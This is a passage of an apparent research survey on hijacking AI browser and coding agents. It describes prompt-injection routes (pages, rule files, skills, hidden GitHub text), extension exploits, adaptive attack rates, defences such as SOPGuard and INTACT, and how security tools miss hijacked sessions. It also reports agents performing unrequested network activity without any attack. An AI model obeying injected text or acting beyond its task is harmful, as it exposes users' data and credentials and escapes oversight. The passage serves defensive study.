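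Some agents mixed up content from different sites in memory. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list animals from pages that the researchers had visited much earlier. A false statement on one site could resurface in an answer about another, without any injected instruction. The researchers give the example of a phishing page with a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, yet repeat the number weeks later, when it is no longer linked to its source. An investigator who examined only the later session would find a wrong answer but no hostile page, as with a rule file planted in an earlier session.

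A browser agent can leak private data even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another site with private data in it. The agent treated the frame as part of the page and copied some of that data into the box in every run. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

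In the Washington study, the researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in substance. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, even though Atlas was the only product on which the attack had worked. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. According to the paper, Perplexity did not reply either, but a later University of Washington release says the company declined the report. Microsoft supported the research with gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restrictive products, but others can repeat the work using the published test pages.

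Google had already built a partial defense into Chrome called Agent Origin Sets, which restricts the agent to origins related to the user's task and keeps it from seeing frames that belong to unrelated ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are related, or whether hostile content can influence the decision. Iqbal found that when a third party's script writes text directly into the main page, the browser attributes that text to the site itself, so it passes Chrome's check. On 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site's owner.

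### Extensions that pose as the user

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser, such as ad blocking. Many extensions can change the pages a user visits. They are not supposed to control the browser itself, but AI assistants have given them a possible way to do so.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, which the company Forever Security published in September 2026. Its researchers showed that one extension with common permissions could reach the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as the Claude in Chrome extension. Each product has a part inside the browser that can see pages or take actions, and a part on the vendor's servers that directs it. The part in the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. This design relied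 on everything from that page coming from the vendor, but an extension that could alter the page could also issue commands.

The consequences depended on what each vendor allowed its assistant to do. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone, but it could not direct the agent. In Comet, it could read files, direct the agent and obtain the browsing history. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could direct the agent but not read files.

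Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, after an earlier report by the same researcher, Gal Weizman. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, on 2 July. The other three findings have no CVE and are based on Forever Security's own account, although all five vendors paid a bounty, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

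Each of these demonstrations required the victim to have the attacker's extension installed. An extension that can rewrite pages can already do plenty of harm without an agent, so the agent arguably added less to the threat in Edge, Opera Neon and Claude, where it mainly works on web pages. It added more in Chrome and Comet, where it exposed the user's files, which the browser would never have let an ordinary extension read.

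In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a narrower version of the problem in Claude for Chrome. Another extension able to run a script on Claude's website could start tasks involving the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw, called ClaudeBleed, by restricting outside callers to a fixed list of tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, that patch changed what could be asked, "but not who could ask it". Claude for Chrome still treated requests made through the page as coming from the user.

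Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic on 21 May and received an acknowledgement the next day, according to *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the problem as part of wider security work. IT-Branschen reports that Anthropic classed a second finding, about skipping permission checks, as informative only. That seems reasonable, since Manifold said an attacker would need another vulnerability to exploit this finding. Both findings still worked in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July.

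In the default mode, the forged task can't run until the user clicks an approval box. A user who has turned on "Act without asking" doesn't see this box. Even in the default mode, an inattentive user may approve the task, because a request to read a recent document looks like something they might well have asked for. If a record showed the task and the user's approval but not which program started the task, the attack would look like ordinary use.

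### Where browser agents meet coding agents

The distinction between coding agents and browser agents is becoming less useful. The EMBRACE disclosures of October 2026 concerned browsers built into five coding tools. A coding agent can use such a browser to test the website it is building or look up documentation, but it then reads text from the open web and may also have access to a command line. If the agent can run programs, an attacker who injects instructions does not need to find private data in another tab.

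An attack can also go from the browser to a desktop agent, as in a flaw involving Claude Dispatch that Forever Security published in November 2026. Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on a different one signed in to the same account. Dispatch treated instructions from the website as the user's own, and Claude Desktop accepted them from Dispatch.

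The second computer matters most for an audit. In Weizman's example, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and a malicious extension in the employee's home browser then runs code on that laptop. The employer's EDR could record Claude Desktop starting a program, but the extension would be on a machine the employer does not monitor.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying design remains because features such as Claude Code Remote Control also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. Forever Security benefits from that broader conclusion because it promotes governing extensions and agents as part of endpoint security. Still, those features are meant for remote control, and any of them needs a reliable way to tell the account's owner from a script running on the owner's page.

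### A same-origin policy for agents

When an agent can carry data between sites that the browser keeps separate, one remedy is to enforce that separation inside the agent too. Trail of Bits called for this in January 2026 in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, after the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Wang and colleagues have since built a version, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS.

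SOPGuard keeps a database of labels that record where text came from. When the agent reads an email, SOPGuard labels the text with the mail site's origin, and any summary the model writes of that email inherits the label. If the agent then tries to enter the summary as a comment on the ticket, SOPGuard finds that the label doesn't match the ticket's origin and blocks the transfer unless the user approves it. The check doesn't depend on recognising the ticket's text as malicious, so it works whether an attacker caused the transfer or the agent made a mistake.

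In the authors' tests, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, with no statistically significant drop in the tasks the browser completed.

The larger drawback of a strict same-origin rule is likely to be interruptions. People want browser agents largely for tasks that cross sites, such as reading a flight confirmation in the mail, booking a hotel on another site and putting both in a calendar. Each step that carries information to another site could trigger a question to the user. Mail and calendar services from one company often have different host names, so even moving a date between them would count as crossing origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably act on security warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful. Claude Code's users approve the vast majority of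 its requests, which gives little reason to expect that people using browser agents would be more careful.

A vendor could reduce the number of questions by approving common pairs of sites in advance, but an attacker could use any approved pair as a route. Firefox AI Mode avoided the problem because it could do very little, and it was the least risky product in the University of Washington study. The researchers concluded that there was no clear way yet to fix the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. In an FAQ published with the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious with agentic browsers, particularly Claude for Chrome. The paper goes further and recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now.

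Iqbal proposes a different compromise, INTACT, which works within a single page. It records which party created or changed each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that the text of an advertisement cannot influence a decision about the checkout button. The harness allows only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. In a test on 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent down, though Iqbal expects processing elements in parallel to remove most of the delay. INTACT does not cover attacks that span several pages, which would require SOPGuard.

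Neither design fully handles the ticket. An origin identifies a site but doesn't show who wrote the text on it. A stranger's comment and the developer's private repository can both sit on GitHub, under the same origin, so SOPGuard would detect no mismatch if the agent copied code from one to the other. INTACT would keep the comment's text away from decisions about other elements, but it trusts content from a site's own servers, and GitHub's servers deliver the comment. An audit record that names only the website would have the same weakness, because it would also need to name the text's author to show who had influenced the agent.

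| Class | Trust assumption that failed | What the attacker needs | What is at risk | Disclosed example | Vendors' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in page content | Text on a page informs the agent but does not direct it | A page, email, invitation or post that the agent will read | Whatever the agent can do in the user's logged-in session | Zenity redirected five browser agents with ordinary content | OpenAI fixed BioShocking in Atlas; Anthropic attempted a patch and blocks its agent from some sensitive sites |
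| Data or authority carried between sites | The same-origin policy keeps sites apart even when an agent can read and act on both | Content on one site, and an agent with access to another | Private data and logged-in accounts on other sites | Atlas carried text between a page and a frame from another site | Google restricts Chrome's agent to related origins; OpenAI declined the Washington report; Anthropic did not reply |
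| Extensions that pose as the user | A command that comes through the vendor's page comes from the vendor or the user | An extension running in the victim's browser | The agent's powers, including local files in Chrome and Comet | BragJack reached five products; Manifold triggered tasks in Claude for Chrome | Google and Microsoft issued fixes; Anthropic limited the tasks, but Manifold's finding still worked in July 2026 |

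## How often do these attacks succeed, and how common are they in practice?

A prompt injection attack does harm only if someone plants hostile text where an agent will read it and the agent obeys that text. Researchers measure these two events separately, and neither rate can be inferred from the other. In tests, they plant the text themselves and count how often the agent obeys. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, how the text reaches the agent and the number of attempts. In surveys, researchers search live web pages or repositories for such text, and they have found few serious attacks among many millions of items.

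### Coding agents and browser agents in tests

AIShellJack, the test framework that exploits trust in rule files, produced some of the highest early success rates. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework opens a project containing a poisoned rule file, gives the agent an ordinary coding task and records the commands it runs. Its 314 payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In 2025 the team ran it against Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 on five real codebases, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

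Both tools were vulnerable with every model tested, and the rates were similar across programming languages, but the article gives no separate rate for each tool and model. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the 84% rate to data theft and the 41% rate to attempts at lasting access, but that breakdown does not appear in Liu and colleagues' article, so the overall range is safer to cite.

The agents also ran commands that the attacker had not written. One agent, following a payload's instruction to find cloud credentials, first scanned the whole disk and then narrowed the search to the home directory. Searching logs for an attack's known commands could therefore miss it. Turning off the agent's terminal access did not fully solve the problem, because an agent could still write harmful code into the project for the developer to run later.

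Those models are now several generations old. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as both browser and coding agents. The browser benchmark, published in June 2026, has 793 episodes, each a single run through a task on a test website. In 564 of them, the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did short reading tasks. These models followed the attacker 6.5% of the time, and only when the attack tried to make them abandon the task.

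In 140 longer episodes, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did what the attacker wanted, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Saban excluded a banking task that accounted for two apparent successes, because its correct answer had changed during the experiment. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system instructions told it to follow any notices on the page, which suggests that its resistance comes from training rather than a written warning.

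The same two models did much worse with hostile skill files. One handwritten attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts. The average over three attacks was 33.3%, so the other two failed in all 80 attempts. Against GPT-5.4, the best attack succeeded in 79 of 100 attempts, and the average over six attacks was 66.8%.

Saban's explanation is that developers have trained their models heavily against hostile web pages and much less against hostile skills. That is plausible, but training is not the only difference. An agent is supposed to follow a skill but only take information from a web page, so even a model that handles this distinction well might obey a hostile skill more readily. The attack texts and scoring also differed. A program checked the browser runs for specific signs of compliance, while a language model judged the coding runs.

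The browser result is limited partly because Saban wrote the attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers, which had reported success rates of 42% to 98%. Four of the six papers Saban audited used models that are no longer available and did not release their optimised attack texts, so nobody can repeat those tests exactly. In a further 20 runs with hostile text inside a page's content, the newer models attempted the attacker's action five times, though login pages mostly stopped them from getting further.

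### What the developers' own tests show

AI developers publish some injection results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. These results depend heavily on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts the tester allows. Anthropic's figures have fallen sharply over about a year:

| Test | Attempts allowed | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser injection, Anthropic's internal test | Many, with the best one counting | Sonnet 4.5: 49.36% | Sonnet 4.6: 1.29% |
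| Coding injection with an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |
| General injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan | 15 | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |

Saban quotes the browser figures from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding figures from the June 2026 card for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the Gray Swan figures from the July 2026 card for Opus 5. It also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September 2026 card for those models, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved further.

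Safeguards outside the model account for part of the progress. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with them.

A good result for one kind of agent does not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, whose card appeared in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Saban's tests, coding was instead the more dangerous setting, probably because Saban delivered the attacks in skill files. A low success rate for one route into a coding agent therefore gives little assurance about the others.

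VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers, so outside tests give a better comparison with OpenAI and Google. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attack success rates against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those models date from late 2025, and the adaptive tests below include newer ones from both companies.

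### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can file one ticket can often file a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even a low success rate per attempt can therefore be a serious risk for an agent that reads every new ticket.

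The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and later attempts go into scenarios that the model nearly always resists. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed against one target in 100 and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on a target chosen at random would then succeed 1% of the time, rather than the 63% that the formula gives.

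Attackers who learn from each failure succeed more often. Maloyan and Namiot's review reports that such adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences, but its own table supports that figure only loosely. The table, which uses results from tests that Nasr and colleagues published in 2025, lists six detection systems that adaptive attackers bypassed 78% to 93% of the time. Only three of the six rates exceed 85%. Elsewhere in the review, "85%+" refers to the share of attacks that compromised at least one of several platforms. That share cannot be read as a success rate, because it would include an attack that worked on one platform and failed on all the others.

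Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured adaptive attacks on newer models. They gave seven models 1,024 web tasks, each with an injection on the page. If the injection failed, other models examined the agent's actions and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions from the first-attempt rate.

| Model | First attempt | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | Up to 64 adaptive attempts (measured) | Measured, where the attack required a change such as an edited file |
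|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The formula greatly overestimates the risk for Sonnet 5 and underestimates it for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. First-attempt rates are also a poor basis for choosing between models. First attempts succeeded less than a third as often against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5, but adaptive attacks succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2.

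These attackers could reset the page and study the agent's behaviour after every failure, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may never learn how it responded. But attempts against different people are not independent. If a hundred employees use the same agent, a text that works against one employee's agent has a good chance of working against many of the others. Even across different models, attacks on 284 of the 1,024 tasks succeeded against all seven.

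### Injections on live web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest an injection. It found 27,860 matches and, after review, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two services that index internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

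Few of these injections were like the ticket, where a stranger writes on someone else's site. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections found in the crawl, and users' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%. Operators mostly wanted to interfere with AI systems that collect their content. Across the full set, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the system's output (usually by making it produce junk), 4,093 to restrict the use of data, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors, with some having more than one aim. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

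The researchers also tested 13 models on these injections by having them summarise web pages. Small models reading plain text followed them up to 8% of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, which fits Iqbal's argument that harnesses discard useful information when they flatten a page. A search for known phrases misses injections with unfamiliar wording, so the count of injections is a lower bound, and the most carefully written attacks are probably the most likely to be missing.

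BrowseSafe++ is closer to what browser agents encounter in use. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, built the benchmark from injections on pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. It contains 32,187 pairs, each with a page containing the injection and a matching page without it, along with a user's task. The researchers kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding content to protect privacy.

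We can't tell from this number how often agents encounter injections, because BrowseSafe++ does not report how many pages they read in total. The researchers began with about 1.15 million pages that a classifier or a set of text patterns had already flagged. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote twice on each page and kept it if at least four of the six votes found an injection. 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed, and later checks removed more. BrowseSafe++ does show that people's browser agents encountered tens of thousands of distinct pages with injections in about a year. As written, those injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks (first column of the table above).

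### Hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, carried out a similar survey of GitHub, published in November 2026. They examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers, then used two language models and a manual review to find the passages addressed to AI. They confirmed 2,281 findings in 435 repositories:

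| Purpose | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project directing its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of a code review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Most findings in the largest group are notes that agents leave for one another. For example, an agent may post a hidden marker claiming an issue so that other agents leave it alone. This use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

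The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, but the attackers chose their targets with some care. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied how the project ran its agent. The most common aim was to steal secrets, in 19 cases. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use, so some attackers may have been researchers, but those services could still have received real secrets. The hidden text of 34 attacks was still in place on 10 November 2026, sometimes in issues that maintainers had closed.

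Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied fully or partly with eight (19%), and the other four models complied with none. Small models are a natural choice for a job that runs on every new ticket, so the most exposed agents may also be among the least resistant. The 19% is a rough guide at best, because the test covered only one response per attack and approximated the projects' real instructions.

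The survey also leaves out attacks that use visible text, like the Comment and Control attack on Anthropic's review tool, which used the title of a pull request. It doesn't cover poisoned rule files or skills either. For skills, Liu and colleagues cite a February 2026 scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. Snyk sells security products, and a skill can have a critical issue without being malicious. Even so, the scan suggests that problems may be far more common in skills, where Saban's attacks worked best, than in GitHub issues.

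### What a scanner would flag

A scanner that flagged every piece of hidden AI-directed text on GitHub would raise about 53 alerts for every attack, based on Nakibly and Babo's figures. Two thirds of the alerts would concern projects directing their own agents, and that share would grow as the practice spread. The alerts would also be concentrated, since five repositories account for 39% of the findings. Maintainers of a project that coordinates its agents this way would see alerts constantly and would soon have reason to ignore them.

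A scanner that tried to judge intent would not necessarily do better. Of the items that reached manual review in the survey, the stronger of the two language models had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found another 11 attacks among the items it had labelled as attempts to steer an AI's writing. Searching for suspicious phrases also worked badly. In a one-month trial, 116 of 123 matches were false positives, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

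Authorship was far more informative. Project insiders wrote 94% of the text that directs a project's own agents, while accounts with no link to the target project wrote most of the attacks. If the scanner had flagged only hidden text posted by unaffiliated accounts, it would have produced 95 findings instead of 2,281, and 29 of those 95 were attacks. But it would have missed the attacks that repository owners posted in their own projects. Most of these came from one account trying to exploit other people's agents when they visited.

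However, the account that posted a text did not always write it. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden instructions, into each new issue or pull request. Of the 13,141 items that the language models had kept as findings, 60% contained only template text. A scanner that did not compare hidden text with the project's templates would have attributed that text to the contributors.

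Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders before an agent reads it, and keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. Removing all hidden text stopped every attack in their replay, but would also disable the projects' own hidden markers. Exempting any text that looks like a marker would be risky, because anyone who can comment can copy the format. In 10 projects, they found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and did not test whether agents that read the markers check who posted them.

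## What do conventional security tools see when an agent is hijacked?

If hostile text gets past the model and any filter, an organisation can next detect the attack from the agent's actions. Most organisations will look first in the tools they already run.

The ticket example needs a more harmful outcome to give those tools something to record. As before, the coding agent fetches the ticket and opens the credentials file, but this time it also sends the file's contents to a web address the stranger chose. It then writes a good summary. For each tool, the table shows what it would typically log and an ordinary request that could leave much the same entry, though products and settings differ.

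| Tool | Question it answers | What it would log | Ordinary request with a similar entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Is a process behaving maliciously? | The agent's process running commands, contacting an outside address and, if the product logs reads, opening the file | "Find out why the deployment login fails" |
| Web gateway or firewall | Is this destination or traffic acceptable? | Connections to the issue tracker, the model's vendor and the outside address | "Look up how this service works" |
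| DLP | Is sensitive data leaving by a forbidden route? | Possibly a match on the credentials, if it can read the request | "Deploy this to our hosting provider" |
| IAM | May this account use this resource? | The developer's account reading a ticket it may read | "Summarise the ticket" |
| SIEM | Do events from several logs form a suspicious pattern? | Copies of the entries above | Any of these |
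| Code scanner | Does the code contain a vulnerability, a secret or a risky dependency? | Nothing, because the code did not change | "Summarise the ticket" |

### Endpoint detection and response

EDR has the fullest record of the six because it runs on the same machine as the agent. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, describes a monitoring system that Uber built for its own agents. According to the paper, when an agent writes a file, EDR logs the write but not the prompt that led to it, the agent's reasoning about what to write, or the MCP tools it called. The paper concludes that nobody can tell from such a record whether an agent is stealing credentials or saving a configuration file.

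In one example of a hijacked session, a user asks for a summary of a Jira ticket, and the agent reads SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and makes a web request. In a similar staged attack, an email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions in it, so the sender needed no account on the tracker. When a user's Cursor editor fetched the ticket through MCP, the agent read local configuration files and sent out credentials. Uber's system, which collects prompts and tool calls, flagged several stages of the attack.

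The argument is about what EDR products record. The paper doesn't measure how often they miss an attack, because its benchmark compares Uber's system with three other detectors for AI agents, none of them an EDR product. Some EDR products might well raise an alert when a process reads SSH keys and then contacts an unfamiliar address, so the conclusion, though fair for a single file write, is too strong for a sequence like that.

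Alerts of this kind are hard to use on a developer's machine, though, because ordinary development work often looks suspicious. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give the example of `npm install`, which adds JavaScript packages to a project. It downloads code over an encrypted connection and runs scripts through a shell, much as an agent does.

They also list the events that Sysmon, a Windows logging tool, can record: process starts, network connections and, when an administrator enables them, DNS queries (lookups of a site's address) with the process that made each one. The list does not include file reads, so a security team relying only on these events could learn about the outside address but not that the agent had opened the credentials file.

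EDR gets even less evidence from a browser agent. If the developer's browser agent copies private mail into a comment on the ticket, EDR may record only a browser that was already running and connections to sites the developer uses every day. VentureBeat makes a similar point about ClaudeBleed, the flaw that let other extensions send commands to Claude in Chrome. The extensions exchange messages inside the browser, so the attack writes no file and starts no process. This is VentureBeat's assessment, not a test result, but it fits how EDR works.

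### Gateways, firewalls and data loss prevention

A gateway would log the laptop's connections to the tracker, the model's vendor and the stranger's address. The first two happen whenever the agent summarises a ticket. The gateway can block the third if the organisation has not approved that address.

A network gateway would not show which program made the connection. Canale and Soulis note that an approved application and an unapproved script look the same at the gateway if they call the same provider. Encryption hides much of the other information about the connection, and a laptop away from the office may not connect through the gateway at all. The destination might also be a service the company uses, as in Comment and Control, where the agents posted stolen credentials on GitHub.

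Some companies place a gateway between the agent and its model or MCP servers. Li and colleagues considered this for Uber and found that it captured only part of the session. They say that for a gateway to work well, agents would have to send each tool call with the user's original prompt and the reasoning behind the call.

DLP inspects the data rather than its destination. Even in the milder version of the ticket, the file's contents went into the next prompt, which would have sent them to the model's vendor unless the model ran on the developer's own machine. A DLP product that permits traffic to that vendor might not stop it. Uber found hundreds of credentials that its employees' agents had shared outside the company's network.

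Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* claims that data loss prevention (DLP) tools miss credentials inside a web request because the request isn't a file transfer, and treat a message sent through an approved Slack connection as authorised traffic. Zenity sells security for agents and cites no test of a DLP product. The claim about credentials is probably too broad, because many credentials have recognisable formats. Uber checked prompts for such formats inside the agents, and 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real.

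Pattern matching helps less with text that has no fixed format, such as source code or a private email. It also can't determine whether the user wanted the data sent. For example, an agent that deploys software may have to give a key to the hosting provider. DLP could show that the key left the company, but an investigator would need the developer's request to tell whether the agent should have sent it.

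### Identity systems, SIEM and code scanners

An identity system's checks would all be correct during the ticket session, because the developer's account is allowed to read the ticket. The system would probably record nothing when the agent opened the credentials file, since the laptop's operating system checks that permission locally. If the stranger later logged in with the stolen credentials, the identity system's log would show a successful login, perhaps from an unusual place. That entry, made after the theft, might be the first in any of the logs to look wrong.

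Kayne McGladrey, who advises companies on identity risk, told VentureBeat that companies copy a person's permissions to an agent, which may then use far more of them than the person would. A hijacked agent already has those permissions, so it may not cause the refused requests or sudden privilege changes that defenders commonly look for.

A SIEM combines the other tools' logs, so it lacks whatever they failed to record. Zenity says a hijacked session would appear there as an approved program calling an approved MCP server, installing a package and making a web request, with no single event crossing an alert threshold. But a SIEM is designed to analyze events together, so a security team could write a rule to flag any agent that reads a credentials file and then contacts an address new to the company. The rule would catch this ticket if EDR logged the read. It would also flag some legitimate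 deployments, which the team would have to investigate.

The code scanner has nothing to examine because the agent changed no code. If the ticket had led the agent to add a package with a known vulnerability, the scanner could have flagged the package, but it would not have shown that the developer never asked for it. A change with no recognisable flaw would probably pass, even if the agent made it only because a stranger's ticket told it to.

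### Four things missing from the records

To tell a hijacked session from ordinary work, an investigator would need the user's request, the content that changed what the agent did, the link between the steps, and a record of whether a person or an agent acted.

An investigator can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. Summarising a ticket, for example, does not require opening a credentials file. But the comparison gets weaker as requests get broader. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told by a developer to find and fix a bug in the login code. The agent might reasonably read dozens of files, compile the program and run its tests, and it might have a good reason to open a credentials file too. In 0DIN's demonstration, even the command that let the attacker in appeared to serve the user's request.

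Even a clear mismatch with the request doesn't prove that anyone attacked the agent. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 task-model combinations in which the agent passed every test in three runs. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. Eight involved network access the task didn't call for, such as a web search by an agent that was checking a bibliography. Nobody had planted an injection in these tasks. An investigator therefore also needs the content the agent read. If the ticket contained instructions to open the file, the team should remove the ticket and look for other sessions that read it. If it didn't, the agent misbehaved on its own and there is no attacker to look for.

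Zheng and colleagues built a monitor that captures both an agent's exchanges with its model and the operating system's record of what happened. To connect content in those exchanges to the actions that followed, the monitor traces which process started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matches details such as file names. A second model then reviews the combined record.

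In one test, a project's README directed a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This single case study shows that combining the records can expose an attack, but not how often it will.

Some actions happen too late for this kind of matching. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, considers a compromised agent that leaves behind a scheduled job. When the job runs hours later, the agent's process has ended, and the system's scheduler starts the job as a new process. Neither the timing nor the chain of processes can then link the job to the original session.

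EDR can often help show whether a person or an agent acted, because it can trace a command to the process that started it. According to MSSP Alert, CrowdStrike's sensor does this for AI agents' commands, scripts, file activity and connections. The answer is less clear when the two share a process. Some commercial agents run inside the editor's own processes, and a browser agent works in the same browser as its user.

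When an agent acts on another service, that service may record only the developer's account, so its logs often can't distinguish the agent from the developer. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR, acknowledges that agents' actions "can look indistinguishable from legitimate user behavior". Giving the agent its own account would separate its actions from the developer's, but would not show whether it was following its user or instructions someone else wrote in a ticket.

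### The case for watching actions

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, thinks the industry pays too much attention to intent. In TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026), he argues that an agent's intent to contact an untrusted server does no harm unless the organisation lets it make contact. He says EDR can already follow a chain of actions and block an action before it happens. He also told VentureBeat that expecting to understand intent every time is like expecting a program to detect lies from a transcript.

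An attacker who plants an injection in a ticket gains nothing until the agent opens a file and makes a connection. Both actions go through the operating system, whatever the model's reasoning was. There are far fewer ways to get a file off a laptop than to word an injection.

Bühler and colleagues provide some evidence that simple rules about actions can work. They ran OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine on five tasks, each with a skill that directed the agent to a malicious script. Fixed rules watched for four kinds of behaviour:

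- reading credentials and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- contacting addresses that the task's allow list did not include

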